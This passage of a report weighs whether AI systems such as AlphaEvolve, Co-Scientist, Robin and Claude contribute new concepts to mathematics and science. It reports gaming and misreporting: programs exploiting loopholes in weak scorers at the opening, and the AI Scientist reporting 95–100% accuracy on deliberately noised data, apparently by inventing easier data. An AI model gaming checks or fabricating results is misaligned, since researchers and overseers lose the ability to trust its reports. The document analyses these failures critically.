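A poorly designed scorer can also reward invalid solutions. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, but the scorer checks only a thousand points. A program can then raise its score with a function that is negative between those points. Georgiev and colleagues encountered such loopholes and call the result a "cheating phenomenon".

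Hints also helped AlphaEvolve. One problem concerns Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a grid with q points along each side, where lines wrap round at the edges. Every point of the grid must have a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps for that point itself. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. On a two-dimensional grid where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, without saying how, and it found several ways to do so. For q = 101², q log q is about 94,000 and q<sup>3/2</sup> is about a million.

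AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues observe that it uses the advice it receives as fully as it can while keeping the gist of that advice. Setting up a single experiment may take only hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

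In another of the 67 problems, a reversed copy of a function slides across the original, and the goal is to make the largest overlap as small as possible. A cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars. An improvement that cheap probably came from trying many combinations of old ideas, not from a new one. On the Nikodym problem, however, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions, so more attempts cannot always make up for a weaker model.

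### From a program to a proof

The best argument that AlphaEvolve's results contain ideas is that it searches among programs. A graph with 50 points can be written as a long list of connections, but if it has a hidden regularity, a short program can generate it. Searching among short programs therefore favours objects with a structure that people can understand, and the program may show what that structure is.

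Georgiev and colleagues used this in their "generalizer mode". They asked for one program that works for every size of a problem, and scored it on many sizes at once. Showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes helped, because with less data it tended to find more fundamental patterns.

Their best example is a problem about Kakeya sets, on a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime and lines again wrap round at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the question is how few points that takes. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that constructs such a set for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The number of points is at most

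$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. Deep Think, another Google system, worked out this formula from the program and proved that the construction is correct. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The machines went from examples to a general pattern and then to a theorem, which is much more than finding one good arrangement.

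In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof also revealed a connection with elliptic curves, which number theorists have long studied. The connection explains why the leftover terms in the count grow like p<sup>3/2</sup>. The machine produced a new explanation using an established concept, as Harvey did with the pump.

The improvement was small. In every dimension the researchers tried, the new formulas agree with the best earlier ones in their two largest terms. Up to trivial changes of variable, the four-dimensional construction differs from a published one only on a three-dimensional slice of the grid. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that publication, so it had in effect rediscovered most of a known idea and then refined it.

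With Nikodym sets in three dimensions, by contrast, AlphaEvolve's output was a useful starting point, but people recognised which part of it was worth keeping. AlphaEvolve built its sets from complicated curved surfaces, which Deep Think could hardly analyse. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and added an argument from probability. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

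Computer scientists have also used AlphaEvolve's constructions to prove theorems about what computers cannot do efficiently. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve found combinatorial structures that strengthen known results on how hard certain optimisation problems are to solve even approximately. Here, too, people already knew what type of structure would help.

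### Was the kind of answer fixed in advance?

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) argues that AlphaEvolve and FunSearch search a space "whose type is already fixed by the problem statement". The user asks for a known kind of object, such as a set or a sequence. Alan Turing, by contrast, had no list of possible definitions of computation to choose from in 1936. He first had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk following a rulebook. A scorer can compare candidates once someone has decided what to look for, but it cannot make that decision.

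Gangloff also suggests that an example tends to be long and specific to one problem, while a new concept tends to be short and lets people prove things that nobody could prove before. By this standard, the 2,304 numbers of the 48-multiplication scheme are an example. The Kakeya construction comes closer to a concept because it covers infinitely many primes in a few lines, but so far it has refined one bound and has not led to progress on other problems.

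One can object that human mathematicians also start from problems of a fixed type, and that such problems can still lead to new concepts. Évariste Galois, whom Gangloff discusses, wanted to know which equations one can solve with a formula made of roots. His answer introduced groups, which became one of the central concepts of algebra.

If one of AlphaEvolve's programs contained, as a by-product, an early form of a concept like the mathematical group, the scorer would reward it only to the extent that it improved the current construction. Someone would have to read the program, notice the idea and try it on another problem. The programs produced in search mode are hard to read, so such ideas could go unnoticed.

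The broader part of Gangloff's argument, that systems which recombine known moves can never reach a new kind of object, is less secure. It relies on the premise that current systems only recombine, which Gangloff admits is a conjecture based on what they have produced so far. The conjecture would be false if a system proposed a new category of object whose consequences later proved its worth.

Georgiev and colleagues reach a similar but more practical conclusion. In their experience, AlphaEvolve excels when a result is already within reach but nobody has spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also propose calling a problem "AlphaEvolve-hard" if it resists this kind of search. If mathematicians adopt that label, AlphaEvolve will have led to a new category, but one that people defined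 from its failures.

### Letting the model run the search

AlphaEvolve has many successors. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In most of the others, as in AlphaEvolve, a rule written by people selects which earlier programs to show the language model, and the model only proposes the next one.

There is little evidence that these rules are good. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline. Some systems from 2026 therefore let the strategy change during a run. EvoX, for instance, evolves its own rule for choosing earlier programs, but only when a fixed monitor detects that progress has stalled. CORAL goes further and lets its agents decide what to look up and where to search next.

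AgentDiscover lets an AI agent that can write and run code control the whole search. The agent looks up past attempts in a database, runs experiments, writes its own tools and decides which programs to submit. When it gets stuck, it records what it has learned and stops, and a new agent continues from the same database. AgentDiscover matched or improved on the best published results on all eleven standard mathematical and systems tasks. It also improved the published bound on the overlap problem that the cheap model had worked on.

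AlphaEvolve sorts its programs by properties that people chose, such as length, whereas AgentDiscover's database links each attempt to the ideas behind it. The agent can then retrieve the best program for each idea. The categories that organise the search can therefore emerge during the search, forming a modest machine-made vocabulary. These categories may well be familiar programming techniques under new labels, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues judge them only by whether the scores improve.

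None of the program-search systems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe chooses its own objective. In AgentDiscover, a fixed evaluator scores every candidate on a separate server, where the agent cannot tamper with it. The team designed it this way because they found that several evaluators from earlier work had loopholes that let a program score highly without solving the problem.

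## Do automated research pipelines propose new concepts or recombine published ones?

Automated research pipelines, which combine several language models to carry out the stages of a research project, write their hypotheses in ordinary language, whereas AlphaEvolve's answers must be programs that a scorer can run. Clausius defined entropy in a few sentences and a short formula, and any of these pipelines could output text of that kind. Their representation therefore doesn't stop them from naming a new concept, and examining their proposals can show whether they do.

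RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) suggests a reasonable standard for a conceptual discovery: people can understand the idea once it is explained in words, and can then build on it. In June 2025, the paper reported no known case of a language model producing a conceptual discovery comparable to Kekulé's ring. The pipelines have improved since then, and *Nature* published papers on two of them in May 2026.

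### Four pipelines and what people give them

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, does machine-learning research. A person describes a topic, and a language model proposes an idea, searches the literature, and criticises and revises the proposal over several rounds. Under its standard instructions, the model must propose creative ideas that a university laboratory could afford to test and a leading conference would publish. The system then runs the experiments and writes the paper.

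The AI Scientist's reports are not always reliable. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added noise to a dataset, making perfect accuracy impossible. The system's second version still reported 95% accuracy, and sometimes 100%. In some runs it had apparently invented easier data and reported the results as if they came from the original dataset.

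Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in plain language, with any constraints. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents. One generates hypotheses, another reviews them using web search, a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs, and a fourth refines them. The tournament gives hypotheses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time.

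The rating is a weak check on the hypotheses, because it records which one a language model selects as more convincing. Gottweis and colleagues therefore also asked biomedical experts to judge the output on 11 problems. The experts gave Co-Scientist 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and slightly preferred it to three ordinary language models. Its average rank was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference among the four systems. A hypothesis counted as novel if the expert knew of no earlier publication of it, so a new combination of familiar ideas could qualify.

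Robin and Kosmos come from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes how the team applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of sight loss. Robin devised an experimental strategy and proposed drugs, people tested the drugs, and Robin analysed the results and suggested further experiments. Kosmos takes a goal and a dataset, alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature, and writes a report.

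Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that human researchers specified the problem, provided the data and defined success in the best-known results from automated research pipelines. Because people still make these choices, Cao and Yang put the pipelines at L2, below systems that would build their own standards.

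### New uses for known drugs

Much of the laboratory evidence for these systems concerns existing drugs. In one project, Gottweis and colleagues told Co-Scientist to match 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. People defined this search space of 78,200 pairs as strictly as they defined the one for GNoME.

Co-Scientist also had the freer task of finding drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that nobody had tested against the disease, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three of its suggestions for testing, and one, KIRA6, worked well on one type of leukaemia cell. Ten nanomolar halved the growth of those cells, compared with 180 nanomolar for a non-cancerous control. But two of the other three leukaemia cell types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed the control cells at lower concentrations than it harmed those two types. KIRA6 blocks a protein that researchers had already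 studied as a target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist found that earlier work and rated the novelty of its idea as moderate, which seems right.

Robin's main proposal was to treat dry AMD with ROCK inhibitors, an existing class of drugs. Robin also suggested that an experimental drug called KL001 would help cells at the back of the eye clear away waste by altering their daily rhythm (FutureHouse, 2025). To FutureHouse's knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. It is a new explanation of how a treatment might work, but biologists already had all the concepts in it.

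According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team acknowledged that the discovery was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to the move with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised expert Go players in 2016. Some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect, which fits Boden's description of combinational creativity. Many good treatments are obvious in retrospect, so this is a poor objection to the idea's usefulness.

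### How resistance genes cross between species

The most discussed result from any pipeline concerns bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A given tail fits only some species. Some stretches of bacterial DNA use phages to spread. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own heads but needs tails from a phage. Its members can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

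José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, wanted to know why cf-PICIs occur in such a wide range of species when their tails should restrict them to a few. Their experiments showed that the heads leave the cell without tails and pick up tails outside it, including tails from phages that infect other species, so a head made in one species can get a tail that fits another.

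The team asked Co-Scientist the question before publishing the answer. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which lets them enter more species.

Co-Scientist had a lot of help. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that it received Costa's research question, introduction and reference list. The material included a 2023 paper in which the team had shown that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. At that time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Dropping that restriction was the step needed to get from the 2023 paper to the correct hypothesis.

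It is unclear whether Co-Scientist considered the restriction and rejected it. If it did, this might count as a small transformation, since Kekulé also dropped a restriction. Wiggins would call it serendipity if the system broke the rule without taking it into account. A newcomer to a field can have the same advantage over its experts.

According to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a 2026 microbial ecology blog post, the researchers gave the same information to seven other AI systems, and none suggested an interaction between heads and tails. This suggests that the answer wasn't obvious enough for any language model to find. But Co-Scientist ran for days and the other systems ran for minutes, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

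In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) make the ambitious claim that AI can act as "a creative engine". Penadés has said that all five explanations made sense and that his laboratory is now working on one that had never occurred to the team. If that idea is right, it will be better evidence than the match, because people had not already reached it.

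Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, was less impressed. She told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI can combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the work "more of a showcase". The blog post criticizes Co-Scientist's outputs for reading more like research directions than hypotheses. This affects how close the match was, because the statement that cf-PICIs interact with diverse tails does not specify that heads and tails join outside the cell, which is the step that the team's experiments established.

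The comparison of speed is also misleading. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* compares Co-Scientist's two days with the "most of a decade" the Imperial team needed. But the team had to prove its answer in the laboratory, while Co-Scientist only had to propose one and could start from a question the team had taken years to reach.

Co-Scientist produced a correct explanation that it could not have copied, since no published paper contained it. The explanation used the existing concepts of heads, tails and host species. The closest thing to a new category is the "chimeric infective particle", which joins a cf-PICI's head to a phage's tail. That phrase comes from the title of the human team's paper, according to Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

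### What thousands of machine ideas have in common

A few successes cannot show what pipelines usually propose. In a study released in May 2026, researchers used four agent frameworks and six language models to generate 37,802 ideas about AI and machine learning, starting each run from a small set of related papers. They compared these ideas with human papers from the same research areas and with later human papers that built on the same starting set. The machine ideas were substantially more concentrated than the human papers and stayed much closer to the papers they started from.

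A larger experiment with the same design produced 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. The systems tested included the idea-generating stage of The AI Scientist and a reconstruction of Co-Scientist. In each run, the system received the titles and abstracts of five papers. Another language model then split every idea into a research question and one or more methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4% used a method absent from them. A method missing from the five papers may still be well known elsewhere, so the 90.4% is not evidence that the systems invented many methods.

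The researchers also estimated how influential the ideas would be from the citations of the most similar human papers. The machine ideas scored 21% lower than human follow-up papers. This estimate is rough, because for human papers the method's scores had a correlation of only 0.155 with the real citation scores. Ideas from GPT-5.4, by far the strongest of the five models, scored about as high as the human papers, although they covered a narrower range.

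The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI systems. The human authors had read far more than five abstracts, and their papers had passed through a selection process that the machine ideas had not. Some of the prompts also told the systems to build on the papers supplied or to keep the experiment very simple, which would keep ideas close to the starting point regardless of the model's ability.

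Topic similarity is also an unreliable way to detect new concepts. Clausius wrote about heat, work and temperature both before and after he defined entropy, so a program that compares topics might group the two sets of papers together and miss the new concept. A proposal to treat asthma with prime numbers would score as very original even though it makes no sense. These experiments are good evidence that the systems explore a narrow range, but only the split between questions and methods comes close to measuring conceptual change.

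A different test gives more direct evidence of recombination. Researchers took high-quality human papers, identified the few earlier works that had probably inspired each one, and asked language models for a new idea based on the same works. The models disproportionately proposed connecting existing lines of research or combining existing methods. The human authors had identified research opportunities in more varied ways.

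Different models also tend to produce the same ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the answers converged. They attribute this partly to the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, which favours the consensus. They argue that adding more agents does not help much, because a critic agent can only choose among ideas that the model already tends to produce.

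When one agent criticises a hypothesis, the criticism becomes part of the model's next input and can lead it to an idea it would not have produced at first. Gottweis and colleagues found that repeated refinement made Co-Scientist's hypotheses substantially better, though better hypotheses are not necessarily more varied. In the 12-field experiment, systems that could search the literature moved further from their starting papers, but their ideas came hardly any closer to what human researchers went on to study.

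### Who decides what is worth pursuing

A pipeline can list hundreds of hypotheses in a day, but a laboratory can test only a few, so someone has to choose among them. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, distinguishes agenda-setting, or judging which questions and hypotheses deserve attention, from execution-level tasks such as AlphaFold's, in which people have already fixed the goal. Co-Scientist's tournament does some agenda-setting, although experts made the final selection for the drug tests.

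SciMuse uses a language model to suggest research projects. Its developers asked 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting 4,400 of the suggestions were, and nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5. The developers then trained programs to predict the ratings, so that they could rank new ideas without asking anyone. These ratings reflect what established scientists find interesting today. If a concept's value will become clear only through theories that do not exist yet, a program trained on such ratings has little basis for judging it, which is the severe form of Cao and Yang's verifier gap.

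A second group of systems forecasts research by treating the literature as a network. Each point is a concept from published papers, and a line joins two concepts that researchers have studied together. The systems predict which lines will appear next, so they can propose new pairs of known concepts but cannot add a concept that nobody has written about. Their designers set this limit, much as GNoME's designers limited it to repeating crystals.

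Khosrowi doubts that accurately predicting which topics scientists will study is a good way to advise them on what to study. The programs learn from research that people completed and published, which leaves out ideas that lost their funding or never seemed strategic. Scientists may also benefit most from hearing about a promising idea that nobody is likely to pursue. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If funding agencies follow them, the predicted topics will grow, and the program will look accurate whether or not those topics were good choices. Khosrowi leaves open whether these systems can lead to genuinely new discoveries.

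AI already seems to affect which topics scientists choose. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrinks by 4.6%. The analysis covers AI tools of all kinds, most of them much simpler than research agents. Bisht and colleagues think the range shrinks because AI works best where there is plenty of data and something easy to measure.

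### Do agents widen the range of hypotheses?

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues are more hopeful. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), they argue that many fields have vast spaces of possible models, such as families of theories of gravity, and that scientists guided by intuition have explored only a small part of them. Agents can generate models, test them against data and suggest experiments to distinguish between those that fit. Some of the researchers built Denario, a system of this kind. In a controlled demonstration, they asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a kind of mathematical instability, and it found them on its own.

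The narrowness of current ideas may also be a design choice. Khosrowi describes a system by Jamshid Sourati and Evans that uses records of who has worked with whom to estimate which discoveries scientists are likely to make unaided. It can then search for "alien" hypotheses, such as an unexpected property of a known material, that no one is well placed to think of. Sourati and Evans report that these outperform published discoveries. A program designed to favor hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to consider can evidently avoid some of the crowding in the 37,802 ideas.

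Agents can reach hypotheses that people have missed, such as KIRA6 and the idea that Penadés's laboratory is now testing. There is much weaker support for the claim that agents widen the range of scientific questions, since about nine in ten of the ideas in the larger experiment kept a question from the supplied papers. None of the four pipelines has produced a clear case of a new concept. The hypotheses that people have tested combine existing concepts in new ways, even though the systems were free to write anything.

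Jimenez and colleagues would expect this. They think AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for what is within reach of existing knowledge, but that people create new "possibility spaces". Their examples are Newton, Maxwell and Einstein, a demanding comparison for a system that has existed for two years. They also say that perhaps the overwhelming majority of human papers stay within the adjacent possible. A fairer test would compare how often ordinary research papers and machine ideas introduce a concept that others reuse. If one human paper in 10,000 does so, a pipeline as good as people would have produced about four such concepts in 37,802 attempts, and they would be easy to miss.

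## Have the AI proofs of 2026 introduced new mathematical ideas?

AI systems made their greatest progress in 2026 in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof in hours, while testing a hypothesis in a laboratory may take months. Between May and November they settled hundreds of open problems, including the most famous, the Riemann hypothesis. Several of the most important proofs exist in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean can show that an argument is valid, but not whether it contains an idea that mathematicians will want to use again.

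### Solving a problem and building a theory

By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no single formula using roots solves every fifth-degree equation. Some of these equations can still be solved with roots, such as x<sup>5</sup> − 2 = 0, which has the fifth root of 2 as a solution, while others, such as x<sup>5</sup> − x − 1 = 0, cannot. Gangloff points out that no list of examples could explain the difference.

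Galois explained it by looking at how an equation's solutions can be rearranged. Take (x<sup>2</sup> − 2)(x<sup>2</sup> − 3) = 0, whose solutions are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. They have 24 possible arrangements, but only four keep every true equation between the solutions true. Swapping √2 and −√2 is one of the four, while replacing √2 with √3 is ruled out because it would turn (√2)<sup>2</sup> = 2 into 3 = 2. The four permitted rearrangements form a group, and Galois proved that a formula made of roots exists exactly when the equation's group can be broken down in a certain way. The group of x<sup>5</sup> − 2, which has 20 members, can be broken down this way, but the group of x<sup>5</sup> − x − 1, which has 120, cannot.

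Galois answered the question by inventing a new kind of object, the group, which later turned out to cover many kinds of symmetry that mathematicians had been treating separately. Mathematicians call this kind of work theory building. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) calls it at least as significant as problem solving. He explains that people rarely had to separate the two because solving a hard problem usually produced a new technique, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure overall progress. He expects AI to weaken that link, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

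Twenty-five Fields Medallists, including Tao, made a similar point in an open letter in September. They called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. The medallists were describing what they value, so their statement doesn't establish whether the AI proofs contain new ideas.

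### Examples and counterexamples, May to August

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 4 partners at that distance. With spacing 1/5 it has 12, because 3 steps across and 4 steps up is also a distance of 1. Erdős found that with a well-chosen spacing, the number of partners keeps growing as the grid grows, though very slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any ε above zero the number of pairs eventually stays below n<sup>1+ε</sup>, but the model showed that this is false for some ε.

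In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers discussed two of them days later in a blog post, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). One was whether every group is sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of the group as closely as desired. OpenAI's model constructed the first group that is not sofic. Gowers calls the problem one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory, but notes that mathematicians had already proposed several ways to build such a group and that few of them, if any, firmly believed that all groups were sofic. People had therefore defined non-sofic groups before anyone knew whether one existed.

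The other result was in Ramsey theory. The problem is to find the largest n for which every line between two of n points can be given one of k colours without making a triangle of a single colour. A simple construction doubles the number of points with each extra colour, which gives 256 points for eight colours. A better one uses a pentagon with sides of one colour and diagonals of another, so that five points need only two colours. Repeating this pattern gives 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 points for eight colours. OpenAI's model proved that the largest possible n grows faster than C<sup>k</sup> for any constant C. Gowers had worked on the problem long ago and had looked for sparser patterns than these, which turned out to be the right direction.

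Gowers reports that experts who see such solutions are often amazed at first that the problem has been solved, then realise that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with the right small hint. He offers this as an impression, but it fits what he says about both problems.

A fourth result from that summer came from Anthropic, where staff had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude failed, but in the attempt it proved that more than two thirds of them do. Anthropic modestly describes this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Number theorists took up the result quickly. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include a September paper by Lamzouri that gives a new proof of the two-thirds result and an October paper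 by Knausgård that raises the share to 67.35%. Because both papers re-prove or improve the same theorem, they are evidence that experts found the argument worth studying, but only weak evidence that it contains a concept useful elsewhere.

### Gowers's explanation

The most famous results up to August were nearly all examples or counterexamples. Gowers rejects the simplest explanation for this, that language models are good at statements of the form "there exists". Ordinary proofs are full of such statements too, because proving a theorem often means finding an intermediate property that leads from the assumptions to the conclusion.

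He suggests instead that the models benefit from knowing a lot of mathematics and being able to try many things quickly. These strengths suit some ways of looking for an example, such as testing the standard cases or choosing an object at random. They are less suited to others, such as starting to prove things about an object before deciding what it is and letting each step of the argument narrow down the choice. That method only works if the mathematician can tell whether the argument is making progress.

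Gowers calls this ability a "nose". Suppose a proof takes 15 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. There are 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences, but someone who can rule out all but two moves at each step has only 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000, to search. In his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, Gowers found that the model lacked this ability. It repeatedly claimed to have reduced a problem to a narrower one without getting closer to a solution. He thinks one reason is that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the models have little to learn from.

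Gowers expected the models to acquire a nose quite soon, though The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* complains that some readers took his post as a sceptic's verdict. To convince him, a model would have to produce a proof as surprising as one from 2016, when mathematicians found a new method for limiting the size of cap sets, the sets of points that FunSearch later searched for. The method made the old bounds obsolete and was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians then rushed to find out what else it could do.

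### The 722 manuscripts

Gowers's generalisation held for less than two months. In September OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, three of which it later withdrew. The AI newsletter thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, to one internal model, which used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. The release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central statement about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently, even approximately. It also lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large as the one AlphaEvolve contributed to in August.

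A jump of that size is hard to explain as better tuning of the existing method. But the reactions thezvi collected are mostly about the importance of the results, with little about how the proofs work, so for most of the 722 manuscripts, nobody has yet said publicly whether they contain new ideas.

The best-studied exception is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts 78,627. The formula's error depends on where Riemann's zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. If they all have real part 1/2, as Riemann conjectured in 1859, the error in the count of primes up to x never grows much faster than √x.

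Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region near the edge of the strip that got thinner higher up. OpenAI's model ruled them out in a band of constant width. If such a band started at 0.9, the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10<sup>20</sup> would be at most roughly 10<sup>18</sup>. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to roughly 10<sup>10</sup>.

Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had not expected to see this proved in his lifetime. But when researchers examined the 199-page proof, they found many familiar ideas. Keating told the Hindustan Times that it uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with", though perhaps nobody had had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. Doing so would have made a person famous, and in Boden's terms it is combinational creativity.

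### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a wider family of functions. The next day, two groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof was correct.

The note contained no readable proof. Alpöge wrote that it would be inappropriate to publish Claude's explanation in ordinary language, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the figure, but three days later he said it had been a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he didn't want a badly written account attached to this problem and thought he could not produce a readable one. He also admitted the Lean code was "full of garbage", although it compiled.

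His note does describe how he and Claude divided the work. The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

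Making a zero count more than once requires derivatives. For example, (x − 3)<sup>2</sup> has a double zero at 3 because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's argument does not carry over to the primes. Alpöge knew of a simplified "toy setting" that combined two quite different ideas, one of them new, and he steered the work towards a similar situation. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A long chain of theta lifts can imitate a repeated zero.

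Alpöge says that at this point Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example is the length of the chain. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces the passage, in which Alpöge says there were tens of such moments. The Hindustan Times reports that he admits in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied steps that he did not fully understand.

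The first experts to look at the code could not say how new the proof was. Keating thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to know how much of it was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques, but that it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, called it ridiculous that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

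### What mathematicians have learned since

The final argument in the Riemann hypothesis proof needs only 6.6% of the 17 million lines of code, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest builds the tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had written in Lean before. The length of the proof is therefore a poor guide to how much new mathematics it contains.

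On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. To do this, they replaced definitions with their full text, simplified the long, flat argument, and then introduced definitions again. Claude wrote all the code, so it chose which pieces to name, much as DreamCoder does when it adds functions to its library. These definitions clearly shorten one proof, but Cao and Yang's first condition requires a primitive to save space over a whole family of problems, and nobody has tested that yet.

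The shortening soon slowed. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted more than 2,000 further changes to the readable version in two days. They removed only 1.5% of what the final theorem depends on, and he concludes that small edits are no longer enough and a bigger step is needed. Dehaye used to work on the zeta function and says he was shocked that the AI had used so many of the same ideas as he had. That suggests that some of the ingredients are familiar to specialists, although he was developing his own version of the proof and wanted to establish his priority.

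Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written the clearest account of the argument so far. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises it as 15 steps that link the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and smaller than 1,024 has to be zero. A conflict like this eventually produces the exponent 1/2. Number theorists have used contradictions between divisibility and size for over a century, even if this use of them is new. Rubinstein wrote his account with help from three AI systems, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the 265-page version of 22 November as incomplete.

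The proof may also have passed a first test of whether its method can be reused. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two further families of number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the Lean code compiles. The code assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly. The extension came nine days after the original proof, but it covers closely related problems, and Alpöge had already said he expected the method to go further in this direction.

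Alpöge thinks the most important concept is still missing. In the simpler setting where Stepanov worked, mathematicians attach a space called H<sup>1</sup> to each curve, and the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis follows from its structure. Nobody has defined a counterpart for ordinary number systems. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, Alpöge thinks people might use arguments like his and Claude's to work out that definition. He also believes that the hypothesis should be easy to prove, and that any real difficulty is a sign that mathematicians don't yet have the right framework.

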